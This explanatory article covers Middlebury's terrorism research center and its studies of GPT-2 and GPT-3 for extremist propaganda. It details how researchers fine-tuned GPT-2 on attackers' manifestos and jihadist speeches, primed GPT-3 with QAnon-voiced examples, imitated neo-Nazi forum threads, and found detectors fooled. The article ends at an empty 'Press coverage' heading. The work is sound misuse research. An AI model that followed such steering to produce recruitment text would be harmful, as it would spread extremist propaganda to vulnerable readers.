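# Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism and its 2020 study of GPT-3

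## What CTEC is and what it studies

The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) is a research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in Monterey, California, that belongs to Middlebury College in Vermont. Its staff and students study how violent movements recruit, raise money and spread their ideas, mostly online. In 2019 and 2020 they also tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, two AI systems that OpenAI had built to write text. Extremist movements depend heavily on written propaganda, which takes time and skill to produce. In the center's first report on the subject, director Jason Blazakis, deputy director Kris McGuffie and researcher Alex Newhouse examined how such systems might, in CTEC's summary, "drastically scale-up online propaganda efforts".

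### Terms

CTEC defines extremism as the belief that an in-group's success or survival always requires hostile action against an out-group. The definition comes from J.M. Berger, a writer on extremism who is now a senior fellow at CTEC. Because extremism in this sense is a belief, while terrorism is a tactic, a person can be an extremist without breaking the law.

Radicalization is the process of becoming more committed to violent extremism. Newhouse described a common route in an interview with the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. A recruit first doubts journalists and health authorities, then asks who is behind the deception, and finally settles on an enemy, usually Jewish or Black people. Newhouse considers this last step the beginning of extremism. Someone who believes that this enemy threatens his own people with extinction is then close to seeing violence as self-defense.

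A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word in a passage. Given an opening, it continues the text by assigning a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), picking one, adding it and repeating. The continuation therefore tends to resemble the opening in subject, tone and format.

Users can steer such a program toward a particular kind of writing by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. This requires suitable texts, some computing power and some technical skill. Prompting doesn't change the model. In zero-shot prompting, the user asks for something, such as a limerick about rain, without giving examples. In few-shot prompting, the user includes a few finished limericks in the request. CTEC fine-tuned GPT-2 and prompted GPT-3, and its two warnings differ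 in large part because prompting takes much less work.

### History, staff and money

The Institute had a terrorism research center, the Monterey Terrorism Research and Education Program (MonTREP), well before 2018. It was running by April 2010, when a guide to internet resources featured its website, according to Middlebury's *Monterey Terrorism Research and Education Program*. MonTREP studied extremist groups and counterterrorism policy and already employed graduate students alongside professors. Russell Howard, a retired brigadier general and an alumnus, led it for a time.

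Blazakis joined the faculty in the fall of 2018, and the Middlebury Institute announced that he would head its "newly revitalized" terrorism center under the new name. Later documents often omit the predecessor and give 2018 as the founding date. Blazakis had run the State Department's Counterterrorism Finance and Designations Office for the previous ten years, advising the Secretary of State on sanctions against terrorist groups, individuals and states. His plan for CTEC covered threat finance, extremist messaging and terrorist use of the internet, and a database on special operations forces. The AI studies belong with the work on messaging. In an early profile by Eva Gudbergsdottir, Blazakis said that the Islamic State had replaced old men lecturing a camera with young people who knew how to use social media, and that his interest had moved from sanctioning groups toward understanding why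 individuals join them.

McGuffie, a 2019 graduate of the Institute's master's program in nonproliferation and terrorism studies, became deputy director soon after the relaunch. Her background was in editing and writing. The Sarah Scaife Foundation, a private grantmaker, funded the post. According to the Middlebury Institute, she raised funds, managed projects and staff, and did her own research. Newhouse helped start the center as a student in 2018. He became its data analyst and research lead in January 2019 and for the first year also worked on data governance at Sony's PlayStation business. His curriculum vitae dates his own term as deputy director from April 2021 to May 2023, but a speaker biography from the Eradicate Hate Global Summit gives a 2020 start. The later date fits better with CTEC's publications from mid-2020, which list him as digital research lead.

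Katharine Petrich, a political scientist at the Institute who works on insurgency and organized crime, later served as interim director. By April 2026, CTEC listed Blazakis as executive director and McGuffie and Newhouse as non-resident senior fellows. Newhouse is now a doctoral student in political science at the University of Colorado Boulder.

Grants, gifts and client work fund CTEC's research. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave it about $630,000 in the 2021 fiscal year and nearly $700,000 the next year. Logically, a company that tracks disinformation, funded a two-year project to build a database of extremist activity across social media. An anonymous donor gave $2 million, partly for CTEC staff and partly for student aid, which Middlebury Institute's *$2 Million Gift Will Fund Expansion of the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism* describes as the most significant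 gift since 2018. CTEC has also worked with technology companies from the start. Newhouse lists projects with the games platform Roblox, the moderation company Spectrum Labs and an unnamed video platform. In its work with OpenAI, CTEC again brought its knowledge of extremists to a company whose product they might misuse.

Students do much of the work. CTEC had more than a dozen student and alumni researchers within its first year or so, and Newhouse says he managed 30 Middlebury assistants between 2019 and 2023. Middlebury College (2021) budgeted for 3,120 hours of graduate research assistance at $15 an hour in its application for the first DHS grant. CTEC also offers a fellowship with a $6,000 stipend each semester to one student who wants to run a project more independently. The spring 2023 fellow set out to map relationships among possible extremists on the messaging app Telegram.

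### Research on online movements

The neo-fascist web forum Iron March, which ran from 2011 to 2017, is the best documented of the communities that CTEC studies. In November 2019 someone posted its database online, including all the public threads and the private messages, which let researchers follow a violent network from its first conversations. The forum was small. The database listed 1,887 registered users shortly before the site disappeared, according to the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *New Neo-Nazi Web Forum "Fash Front" Reinvigorating Violent Accelerationist Movement*.

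*The Iron March Forum and the Evolution of the "Skull Mask" Neo-Fascist Network* describes how young people who had found no place in older far-right organizations met on the public forum, then moved to private chats. The busiest was a Skype group where members talked over webcams, argued about politics and made prank calls. Newcomers could join only if a member added them. Others formed a study group or played Dungeons & Dragons online. After becoming friends, users looked for members who lived nearby and formed local organizations. British users founded National Action in 2013, and its success gave others a model. Brandon Russell, co-founder of the American group Atomwaffen Division, announced it on the forum in October 2015 and claimed about 40 members. Antipodean Resistance in Australia followed a year later.

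It is harder to establish why some of these groups turned to terrorism. The same article attributes much of the change to the Order of Nine Angles, a British occult movement whose solitary and sometimes criminal initiation rites accustomed members to violence and gave people who lived far apart a shared experience. The change did coincide with the arrival of those ideas, but timing is weaker evidence than the message logs that document the earlier stages.

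In a June 2021 article in the *CTC Sentinel*, a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Newhouse argued that Atomwaffen was part of a network with no central leadership. Journalists and researchers had usually treated it as a parent organization and newer groups as its offshoots. The groups shared members, propaganda styles and chat channels, and when arrests broke up one group, its members turned up in others. Feuerkrieg Division looked like an Atomwaffen branch but had its own leader, an Estonian boy who founded it at 13 and refused to merge with the Americans. Banning or prosecuting a single group, though necessary, therefore leaves most of the network in place.

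The network's members share a commitment to militant accelerationism, the belief, common among violent neo-fascists, that violence should be used to hasten society's collapse. CTEC (2022) traces the strategy to Iron March, and its joint study with Tech Against Terrorism, a body that helps online platforms deal with terrorist content, covers the network's activity on Telegram. CTEC's *Militant Accelerationism Coalitions* reports that two new neo-fascist alliances appeared there in early 2021. Tech Against Terrorism (2022) identified 21 entities in the network between June 2021 and February 2022. Some of them deleted old messages during that time, so researchers who had not already saved the messages would have lost them.

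CTEC also published short briefs on movements in the news, several of them in the months before the GPT-3 paper. One was about the Boogaloo movement, a loose collection of armed Americans who expect or want a second civil war, and its part in the Minneapolis protests after the killing of George Floyd. Newhouse and his co-author Nate Gunesch found that the movement wanted people to see it as anti-racist but had a white supremacist fringe. Another covered the campaign to promote a film tied to QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret cabal of child abusers controls public life. According to a third, the Proud Boys, a far-right group, supported protests against pandemic restrictions while spreading false stories about the coronavirus.

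The work on games came later. With the 2021 DHS grant, CTEC and the nonprofit iThrive Games set out to build a role-playing simulation in which high school students play teachers, researchers or police officers and learn to recognize a recruiter's approach. Stephen Diehl reported for Middlebury that they planned to design it with students and teachers at schools in California, New York and Vermont. According to *DHS FY2021 TVTP Grantee Evaluation*, changes to the game's format caused long delays and reduced testing time, and few schools responded positively. Vice reported in *DHS to Spend Almost $700,000 Investigating Radicalization in Gaming* that the second DHS grant went to a project on extremism inside games, which CTEC ran with Logically and Take This, a nonprofit focused on mental health in gaming.

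### What this gave the AI studies

Much of this research came after the tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3. By September 2020, though, CTEC had produced the briefs on QAnon and the Boogaloo movement, and the Iron March archive had been public for ten months. CTEC had also studied for a client which far-right phrases and messages catch on with an audience, and Newhouse had been leading work on a glossary of far-right vocabulary, slang and images.

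Fine-tuning a model on extremist writing, or including examples of it in a prompt, requires real samples, and CTEC knew where to find them. Its researchers could also judge the results. Most readers can tell whether a paragraph is fluent, but judging whether it would pass among neo-fascists requires familiarity with their jargon, jokes and internal quarrels, which a computer scientist at an AI company probably lacked.

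CTEC's view of how people radicalize is harder to apply to a machine. In its 2021 grant application, CTEC puts the need for belonging near the center of the process. Recruiters exploit adolescents' wish for friends and status, and one radicalized boy told a parent that he had liked the extremists because they took him seriously and never laughed at him. If that is right, company matters more than pamphlets. A program that writes convincing forum posts might provide something like company by answering a lonely newcomer or making an empty forum look busy. But the members of Iron March grew close over webcams and in games, in groups they could join only through someone they knew, and GPT-3 could only write text. Hardly any record of those private conversations survives. The samples CTEC could give a model came from the more public side of such communities, so a good imitation of them would show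 that a machine can produce the talk that draws people in, but not whether it can produce the attachment that keeps them there.

### The center's position in 2026

The Middlebury Institute, which hosts CTEC, is closing. In August 2025 Middlebury's trustees voted to end all of the Institute's in-person programs and two of its online ones, and in April 2026 Middlebury's leaders decided to wind down the remaining online master's degrees in August 2027, according to the Institute's *Middlebury Concluding Programs at the Institute by Summer 2027*. Rubin, in *Soka University announces plan to acquire Middlebury Institute*, reported on August 19, 2026 that Soka University of America, a private university in southern California, would buy the campus and keep some graduate programs under a new Monterey name. The Institute expected the sale to close in September.

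Middlebury has said that another of the Institute's research centers, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, will remain part of the college, but there is no public statement specifically about CTEC's future. According to the Wikipedia article *Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey*, the Institute's "self-sustaining research centers" will stay with Middlebury College. It is unclear whether that includes CTEC, which depends on grants and gifts. CTEC was still publishing in 2026, with student papers on the finances of the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Tayyiba and on whether militants in West Africa could buy heavy weapons through the dark web. Even if Middlebury keeps the center, it will have to find researchers elsewhere, because the degree programs that supplied them end in 2027.

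## The 2019 tests of GPT-2 with OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but declined to publish the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to the risk that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI did not list terrorist propaganda among these risks, but CTEC studied that possibility later in the year as one of four outside groups that partnered with OpenAI on research.

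### Staged release and the research partners

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, a policy it called staged release. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI hoped to learn from each size before releasing the next, and to give other people time to prepare. But other groups could replicate the model without waiting for its release, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had done so.

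Each partner studied a different problem. Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and the University of Oregon looked for bias in the model's output. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could still detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model. CTEC studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the terms of OpenAI's partnerships. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, used a restricted interface to generate text from the larger versions, or did both. The agreement allowed only approved research and required an update every four weeks. Partners also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication, but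 only on safety grounds. CTEC's report appeared as an appendix to OpenAI's own, and its three authors also co-authored the main document. The study was therefore a collaboration with the model's maker rather than an independent audit, although its findings were unfavorable to GPT-2.

A CTEC team member, posting in an online forum as newhaus1994, wrote that they wanted to test whether the risk was real or nonsense. The team member generally favored publishing such technology openly and hoped the research would help people cope with models already in circulation.

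### Four fine-tuned models

In CTEC's October 2019 report, *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie considered two ways extremists might use generated text. They might use it to introduce possible recruits to an ideology, or they might drop very extreme passages into ordinary conversations as a signal to people who already belong. A signal posted under a popular YouTube video, for example, would only have to respond roughly to the original post and take the right ideological position. It wouldn't have to be well argued.

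GPT-2 was not especially good at this without further training. According to OpenAI, it produced reasonable passages about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, and could do poorly on technical or esoteric ones. The CTEC team therefore assembled four collections of texts and fine-tuned a separate model on each:

- The white supremacist collection contained the manifestos of five attackers, including those who carried out the 2019 mass shootings in Christchurch and El Paso.
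- The jihadist collection contained several years of speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State, in English translation.
- The anarchist collection contained 22 issues of *Green Anarchy*, a magazine hostile to industrial civilization, and a book by the anarchist writer Bob Black.
- The Marxist-Leninist collection contained works by Lenin and Mao, a 1988 treatise by the Peruvian insurgents of the Shining Path, and Muammar Gaddafi's *Green Book*, an odd inclusion because Gaddafi presented his theory as an alternative to communism.

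The researchers trained each model for 500 epochs, a limit they chose to prevent overfitting. An epoch is one full pass through the training texts, and an overfitted model has memorized those texts instead of learning their general patterns. However, 500 passes through a few manifestos would make memorization more likely, though they may have meant 500 smaller training steps. They reported no check on how much of the output repeated the sources word for word, so copying might explain some of the consistency they found. They also didn't specify which size of GPT-2 they used when describing their method.

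In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) put the training time at 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented cloud machine. They chose the machine to match the resources of a group without state backing.

For each output, the researchers gave a model an unfinished sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. They used the last sentence of its answer as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four resulting pieces. This gave them longer texts to analyze and let them see whether GPT-2 would stay on its subject when it had only one sentence of the previous piece to work from. They made about 50 of these outputs per model, plus several dozen samples with no prompt.

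The CTEC team read the results and found that the four models differed clearly along ideological lines and mostly kept to the arguments of their sources. But the printed examples are uneven. The Marxist-Leninist one is a fairly plausible factional argument about the working-class movement. The anarchist one uses survey results and national statistics to discuss income inequality, but nothing in the excerpt is specifically anarchist. The jihadist one is full of religious terms and calls to support the caliphate, but many of its sentences are hard to follow. *To See the Future of Disinformation, You Build Robo-Trolls* (Simonite, 2019), an article for WIRED, opens with the white supremacist example, which predicts a Muslim genocide of Europeans, then denies any racism and wishes other races well.

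Another output of the white supremacist model attacked imperialism and Christianity for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam. The researchers traced this to one of the manifestos, whose author had listed common criticisms of Christianity to refute them. GPT-2 had learned to imitate both sides of the argument but did not consistently keep to the author's side. A propagandist would have had to read such text before using it, so automation would have saved less work.

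McGuffie and Newhouse later wrote that the models' text always kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto, whatever the prompt. That style suits a long declaration better than a comment under a video, which was one of the uses that worried CTEC. They also found the models brittle, because a group couldn't easily turn a white supremacist model into a jihadist one and would have to fine-tune again.

### Measuring ideological consistency

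The team wanted a number to support its reading but acknowledged that an "ideology score" would be hard to define. It used two indirect measures based on vocabulary.

The first measure, term frequency-inverse document frequency (tf-idf), picks out the words that distinguish one text from others. In its standard form, the score of a word in a text is

count of the word in the text × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word).

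If there are four texts, a word that occurs in all of them scores zero however often it appears, because log(4 ÷ 4) is zero. A word that occurs 30 times in one text and nowhere else scores 30 × log 4, or about 42. CTEC listed the ten highest-scoring terms for each model. The terms from ordinary GPT-2 covered a wide mix of subjects, while those from each fine-tuned model matched the ideology it was trained on.

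For the other measure, the researchers used software to sort the outputs by topic. They first tried latent semantic analysis, which reduces a large table of word counts to a few dimensions so that texts with similar vocabulary end up close together. With each output assigned to one of four topics, the ideologies formed clear clusters. They then tried latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together, but it worked less well. One topic had the vocabulary of Marxism (imperialism, proletariat, bourgeoisie) and another that of jihadism (jihad, crusader, mujahideen). A third consisted largely of common words such as "say", "time" and "people", and the last combined "european" and "nation" with "anarchist". CTEC conceded that right-wing extremism was not immediately apparent among the topics, and judging by the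 word lists, anarchism didn't have its own topic either.

Even perfect clusters would have been weak evidence of a threat. A model fine-tuned on al-Baghdadi's speeches will use al-Baghdadi's vocabulary. Both measures ignore word order, so shuffling the words in every sentence would not change the result. They also can't distinguish an attack on Christianity from a defense of it, and the white supremacist model confused the two. The four collections differed in more than ideology. One was translated speeches and another was a magazine, so some of the separation may reflect those differences.

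The 2019 tests showed that three researchers with a rented machine could get GPT-2 to write in the language of a chosen movement within a day. CTEC's experiment included no readers, so it didn't test whether anyone would find the results persuasive.

### The Grover test

CTEC also tested whether software could recognize the fine-tuned text. The researchers entered samples into the public web version of Grover, a system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington that can write and detect fake news. Grover had not been trained on output from CTEC's models, and its developers had warned that it might do poorly on text from an unfamiliar source. It labeled most of the fine-tuned models' output as human and was much less accurate on it than on text from ordinary GPT-2. It labeled human-written text correctly almost every time.

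The drop is believable because OpenAI found a similar drop with an unrelated kind of text. One of its simple detection methods detected GPT-2's output with 83 to 85% accuracy, and Solaiman and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 76% after they fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews.

CTEC concluded that detecting fake extremist text in real time was unrealistic, but it saw some use in Grover's few correct detections. If a detector almost never mislabels human writing, an analyst should be suspicious of a network even when only one or two percent of its posts are labeled "machine". Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 2% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones. A network that posts 1,000 machine-written messages would then produce about 20 flags, and a human network of the same size about one. An analyst could easily tell the two networks apart, even though the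 detector missed the other 980 machine-written messages.

The argument depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If that rate is 1% instead of 0.1%, the machine network would produce 20 flags and the human network 10, and an analyst who screened many human networks would occasionally find one with 20 by chance. CTEC described its sample as small, and a small sample is not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth. If a detector makes no mistakes on 100 human texts, its real false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at which the human network would produce more flags than the machine network. Mixing human and synthetic posts also weakens the signal. Even at the favorable rate of 0.1%, a network with 100 synthetic posts out of 1,000 would produce about three flags, compared with one for a wholly human network.

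OpenAI had suggested in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate. CTEC's approach can work with less accurate software because it tests a whole network instead of a single post, and a person makes the decision. It might have been useful to investigators who had other reasons to suspect a network. The published test was too small to establish more than that.

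### Tests with readers

Of the partner studies in OpenAI's report, only Cornell's tested GPT-2's writing on readers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch first used news stories that a person had selected from the model's output. In one group, 72% of readers judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Selecting stories makes a model's writing look better, so Kreps and McCain then ran a larger test with unselected output.

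OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2, all continuing the opening sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on a scale of 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

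| Version of GPT-2 | Mean credibility (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The smallest of these versions scored significantly worse than the other two, whose scores did not differ significantly. The full model received slightly more perfect scores, 19 against 14. Many respondents complained that they couldn't follow the story's logic, and some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it. Readers tended to excuse factual errors if the story seemed plausible overall.

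This is better evidence about readers than anything in CTEC's report, but it concerns a different kind of writing. A news story only has to seem plausible to a stranger, while extremist propaganda has to sound right to insiders or appeal to someone already drifting toward them. A survey of the general public about a ship seizure can't measure either. Readers can also find a story credible without changing their minds because of it, and the Cornell team later took up that question in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*.

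In its report, CTEC planned two studies that would fill part of the gap. In one, extremism experts and other readers would try to tell real extremist texts from fake ones and rate their coherence, fluency and style. In the other, linguists at the Middlebury Institute would look for contradictions and other signs of machine writing. Neither study seems to have been published. *Middlebury alums talk online extremism*, the Middlebury Campus's article on a talk by McGuffie and Newhouse in March 2020, mentions linguistics professors among the faculty involved but gives no results. In September 2020 McGuffie and Newhouse were still recommending a survey of believability as future work. Newhouse's *Research* lists neither study among his publications, and a later survey of experts, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, describes itself as the first rigorous evaluation of the question.

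In OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues write that CTEC "confirmed" that fine-tuning tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. The basis for this is unclear, because CTEC's appendix contains only Grover's labels and no human ratings, and text that fools a detector may still look strange to a person.

### OpenAI's decision to release the full model

In August, OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change its plan to publish the full model. Neither changed the plan, and OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. It listed CTEC's result among its findings, writing that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to generate propaganda for all four ideologies.

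OpenAI gave more weight to what it had seen people do. Its staff had monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, mainly after the press coverage in February, but no direct misuse in public forums and only a few explicit plans. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. These findings fit poorly with CTEC's claim that the most radical communities are among the earliest adopters of new information technology. But nine months is a short time, and extremists organize largely in private channels that such monitoring would miss. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't rule out hidden work by skilled criminals or governments, and knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

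Cornell's results were more relevant than CTEC's to OpenAI's decision about releasing the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI had already published the 774-million-parameter version, so it needed to know how much harm releasing the full model would add. Readers found the full model's stories only marginally more credible than the smaller version's, and OpenAI said that this made it more inclined to release the full model. CTEC had compared ideologies rather than model sizes, so its results couldn't show whether the full model was more dangerous than the versions extremists could already download and fine-tune.

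OpenAI published its own detector alongside the model. The detector identified the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on without human judgment and other evidence, such as when and where an account posts from. The company also acknowledged that anyone trying to evade the detector could study it.

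## The 2020 study of GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened it to selected users in June. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept it on its own servers, and users sent it text through an API (an interface that lets one program use another over the internet) and received a continuation of that text. This let OpenAI monitor what people asked for and cut off anyone who misused the model, which it couldn't do once someone had downloaded GPT-2.

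McGuffie and Newhouse got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API Academic Access Program. Their paper is dated September 16, 2020, but CTEC released it on September 9. That day, Newhouse wrote on Twitter that they had spent the last few months assessing how extremists might abuse GPT-3 to produce more text (reprinted in Gizmodo Australia, 2020).

### From training to prompting

CTEC had needed hours of fine-tuning to bias GPT-2, but it could bias GPT-3 with a few examples in the request. If a request opens with several questions answered by a QAnon believer, GPT-3 will most likely answer the next one as a believer would. A user can get neo-Nazi forum posts or Russian-language comments instead by replacing the examples.

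GPT-3 reduced the time and skill an extremist group needed, but not the hardware. McGuffie and Newhouse noted that running the model still took the resources of a large company. A group could therefore benefit in this way only if someone else ran GPT-3 and let the group use it.

### Factual questions

The researchers first asked GPT-3 about three subjects without giving it examples: the Wagner Group (a Russian mercenary company), QAnon and Atomwaffen Division. In the Wagner test, GPT-3 turned the opening question into a long dialogue, writing further questions as well as the answers. McGuffie and Newhouse called the information about Wagner "generally correct", the QAnon answers correct and the Atomwaffen answers highly accurate. They didn't explain how they had checked the answers.

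GPT-3 got much of the outline right but many of the details wrong. It correctly placed Wagner in Syria, dated the first QAnon posts to October 28, 2017, and traced Atomwaffen to Iron March.

| Subject | GPT-3's answer | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner Group | Its commander, Dmitry Utkin, had been in the Russian parliament since 2016 | Utkin was a former special forces officer and never sat in parliament |
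| Wagner Group | Utkin advised Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, at some point between 1996 and 2004 | Kadyrov became head of Chechnya in 2007 |
| QAnon | "Q", the anonymous author of the posts, wrote that John F. Kennedy Jr. had faked his death | Some followers believed this, but Q denied it in 2018 |
| Atomwaffen | Its founder, Brandon Russell, attended Florida State University | Russell attended the University of South Florida |
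| Atomwaffen | James Mason, author of the neo-Nazi book *Siege*, led the American Nazi Party | Mason joined the party as a teenager but never led it |

GPT-3 also left out important facts. It listed three other members of Atomwaffen without mentioning that one of them had killed the other two in 2017, and its account of Wagner omitted Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who financed the company.

These errors weaken the paper's claim that GPT-3 had "impressively deep knowledge" of extremist communities. The model could reproduce the main facts about a group, but it filled the gaps with plausible inventions. These inventions would mislead someone who wanted to learn about Atomwaffen, but would matter less to a propagandist, who needs text that sounds right to its audience and may not care whether a biography is accurate.

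### The QAnon bot

The paper's clearest result comes from asking GPT-3 the same questions about QAnon with and without examples. Without examples, the answers were neutral, with claims attributed to the posts instead of endorsed. They included statements that there was no evidence that Q worked in military intelligence and that Q had posted antisemitic comments.

McGuffie and Newhouse then asked the same questions again, this time after giving GPT-3 three sample questions and answers written in the voice of a QAnon believer. GPT-3's answers now described Q as a government insider and presented a satanic conspiracy as fact. When they went on to ask about vaccines, its answers described vaccination as a plot to sterilize and kill people, and named the supposed plotters.

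GPT-3 also denied that QAnon was antisemitic, although the examples had listed a Jewish banking family and a Jewish financier among humanity's enemies. Copying the examples' vocabulary would not have made that answer especially likely. A believer would be likely to give it, so GPT-3 had picked up the point of view as well as the words.

The comparison is flawed because one of the repeated questions, about who QAnon is, seems to have been the third of the three examples. If so, the researchers supplied that answer themselves, and GPT-3 reused its wording for the next question. The other answers still changed, and the one on antisemitism reversed completely. Two short transcripts are enough to show that a few lines of text could change GPT-3's answers this way, but not how reliably.

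### Forums, Russian comments and manifestos

In the next test, McGuffie and Newhouse took a thread from Iron March, removed the forum's formatting code, and gave GPT-3 part of the conversation to extend. It could write replies from several imaginary users who shared an ideology but disagreed about details, such as whether their chosen enemy was acting alone or for someone more powerful. It could also start new threads. In one sample, a self-described Atomwaffen leader in Australia looks for recruits and a user in Perth asks for an invitation. GPT-3 could only take in a limited amount of text at once, so it couldn't continue a discussion that had run for years.

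McGuffie and Newhouse considered GPT-3's imitation of Iron March forum threads more dangerous than another manifesto because recruitment usually happens through real or apparent social contact. GPT-3 was trained largely on web text, which may have included Iron March's public threads. The researchers reported no check for copied passages, so it is unclear how much of the imitation was new.

For the Russian test, the researchers gave GPT-3 two real antisemitic posts, each with an English description of its topic, followed by further descriptions in English. GPT-3 replied in Russian. The researchers found more grammatical errors than in the English samples but considered the comments understandable and ideologically consistent. Some of the printed comments don't support that judgment very well. Asked to explain who the enemy is, GPT-3 produced a garbled phrase about a true enemy of all of mankind's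 enemies, which names nobody and reverses the usual meaning. A comment on immigration says only that Russians, like other peoples, want to live in their own country, which a Russian nationalist might well write but so might many people who aren't extremists.

The last test returned to manifestos, the subject of the GPT-2 study. The printed sample contains real text from the El Paso and Christchurch attackers, followed by short statements that GPT-3 wrote in the style of a sovereign citizen (someone who believes that no government has authority over them) and an anarcho-primitivist (someone who wants to abolish industrial society). The researchers called GPT-3 "highly effective" at this task. The two statements sound different from each other and from the attackers, but neither justifies an attack, although the headings present both as written before one. Each statement is also only one paragraph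 long. GPT-2 had produced longer texts in 2019, and this sample is too short to show whether GPT-3 would have stayed coherent for several pages.

### How the researchers chose their samples

To avoid cherry-picking, McGuffie and Newhouse took every example from the first or second attempt at a prompt. This rules out running a prompt a hundred times and printing the best result, but it still leaves some room for selection. If GPT-3 wrote something convincing half the time, a researcher who could choose the better of two attempts would have a convincing text three times out of four, since both attempts would fail only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5).

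The paper presents seven numbered samples from several months of experiments but doesn't say how many other prompts the researchers tried or how many of those failed. It mentions that the forum results depended on the model's settings but doesn't list the settings, so anyone repeating the tests would have to guess them.

The paper reports that GPT-3 was a significant improvement on GPT-2 at generating extremist text. The evidence that it was easier to use is good, because a few examples replaced hours of training, but the evidence that it wrote better is weaker. McGuffie and Newhouse didn't give both models the same task, and they didn't repeat the vocabulary measures or the Grover detection test from 2019. They also didn't test the text on readers or compare it with human-written posts. Their statement that the text would pass in far-right communities is the opinion of two specialists who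 knew that a machine had written it. The opinion carries some weight because they had read a great deal of real extremist writing, but people who already know that a machine wrote a text are poor judges of whether it would have fooled them.

### Four features of radicalizing text

McGuffie and Newhouse connected these samples with radicalization by using a definition from the Danish Security and Intelligence Service. Under that definition, a person searching for meaning begins to question the existing order and moves toward a black-and-white worldview. He builds a new identity around that worldview, comes to feel personally responsible for changing society, and finally expresses a willingness to use violence.

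The researchers then drew on earlier studies of online radicalization to identify four features of content that might push someone along this path:

- It builds a strong group identity by including several viewpoints within a narrow ideology, which attracts newcomers and cuts members off from other opinions.
- It imitates real participation in a large movement, even if the movement is small.
- It allows anonymity, which encourages people to take part more often and makes synthetic posts harder to identify.
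- It regularly and consistently transmits knowledge and narratives that affect how people think, feel and behave. Appeals to feeling, especially about moral wrongs, have the strongest link to behavior.

The forum test fits the first two features quite well, and the QAnon answers are an example of a consistent narrative. Anonymity, however, depends on the website rather than on what GPT-3 writes. The researchers say they designed their prompts around these features, but they didn't score the samples on any of them. Their section on the model's "radicalization efficacy" is two paragraphs of argument about what extremists could do with such text.

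The tests showed that GPT-3 could imitate the kind of material that researchers associate with radicalization. The claim that it could radicalize people is an inference that depends on whether synthetic posts affect readers as human ones do, and on how much any posts contribute compared with friendships, grievances and events offline. McGuffie and Newhouse acknowledged the second problem, writing that online radicalization "continues to resist precise characterization" and that much of the research consists of case studies.

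They also pointed out that extremists might be a difficult audience. People who suspect plots everywhere may suspect that a machine wrote a stranger's posts, and once they know that synthetic text exists, they may trust only sources they can verify. But the same distrust could help a propagandist. The researchers cited the historian Timothy Snyder's argument about RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which presented all media as dishonest and itself as the exception. Someone who has given up on newspapers might accept a flood of synthetic posts instead. The study contains no evidence on which effect is stronger. McGuffie and Newhouse recommended a survey of how believable and effective such text is on different platforms, and a test of whole forums filled with synthetic posts, with very little human editing.

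### The warning about copies

McGuffie and Newhouse worried less about GPT-3 than about an unregulated copy. They described OpenAI's preventive measures as strong, but thought extremists would probably succeed in using an unregulated copy with little experimentation. The paper doesn't describe a test of OpenAI's safeguards. The printed samples show that GPT-3 would write extremist text for approved researchers, so much of the protection must have come from OpenAI's control over who could use the model, which a copy that anyone could download would lack.

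Many of the paper's recommendations would do more about hosted models than about copies. The researchers wanted developers to impose consistent restrictions and release detection tools with their models, and they wanted platforms to use those tools and tell users about synthetic text. They also proposed public education, online norms that favor verified sources, and advocacy like the campaigns over facial recognition. A developer who releases an unrestricted model on purpose would ignore the request for restrictions, and the operators of a neo-Nazi forum have no reason to install a detector. Detection had also looked unpromising in CTEC's 2019 test. Education and advocacy don't require extremists to cooperate, but the paper offers no evidence that either would work.

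### Press coverage

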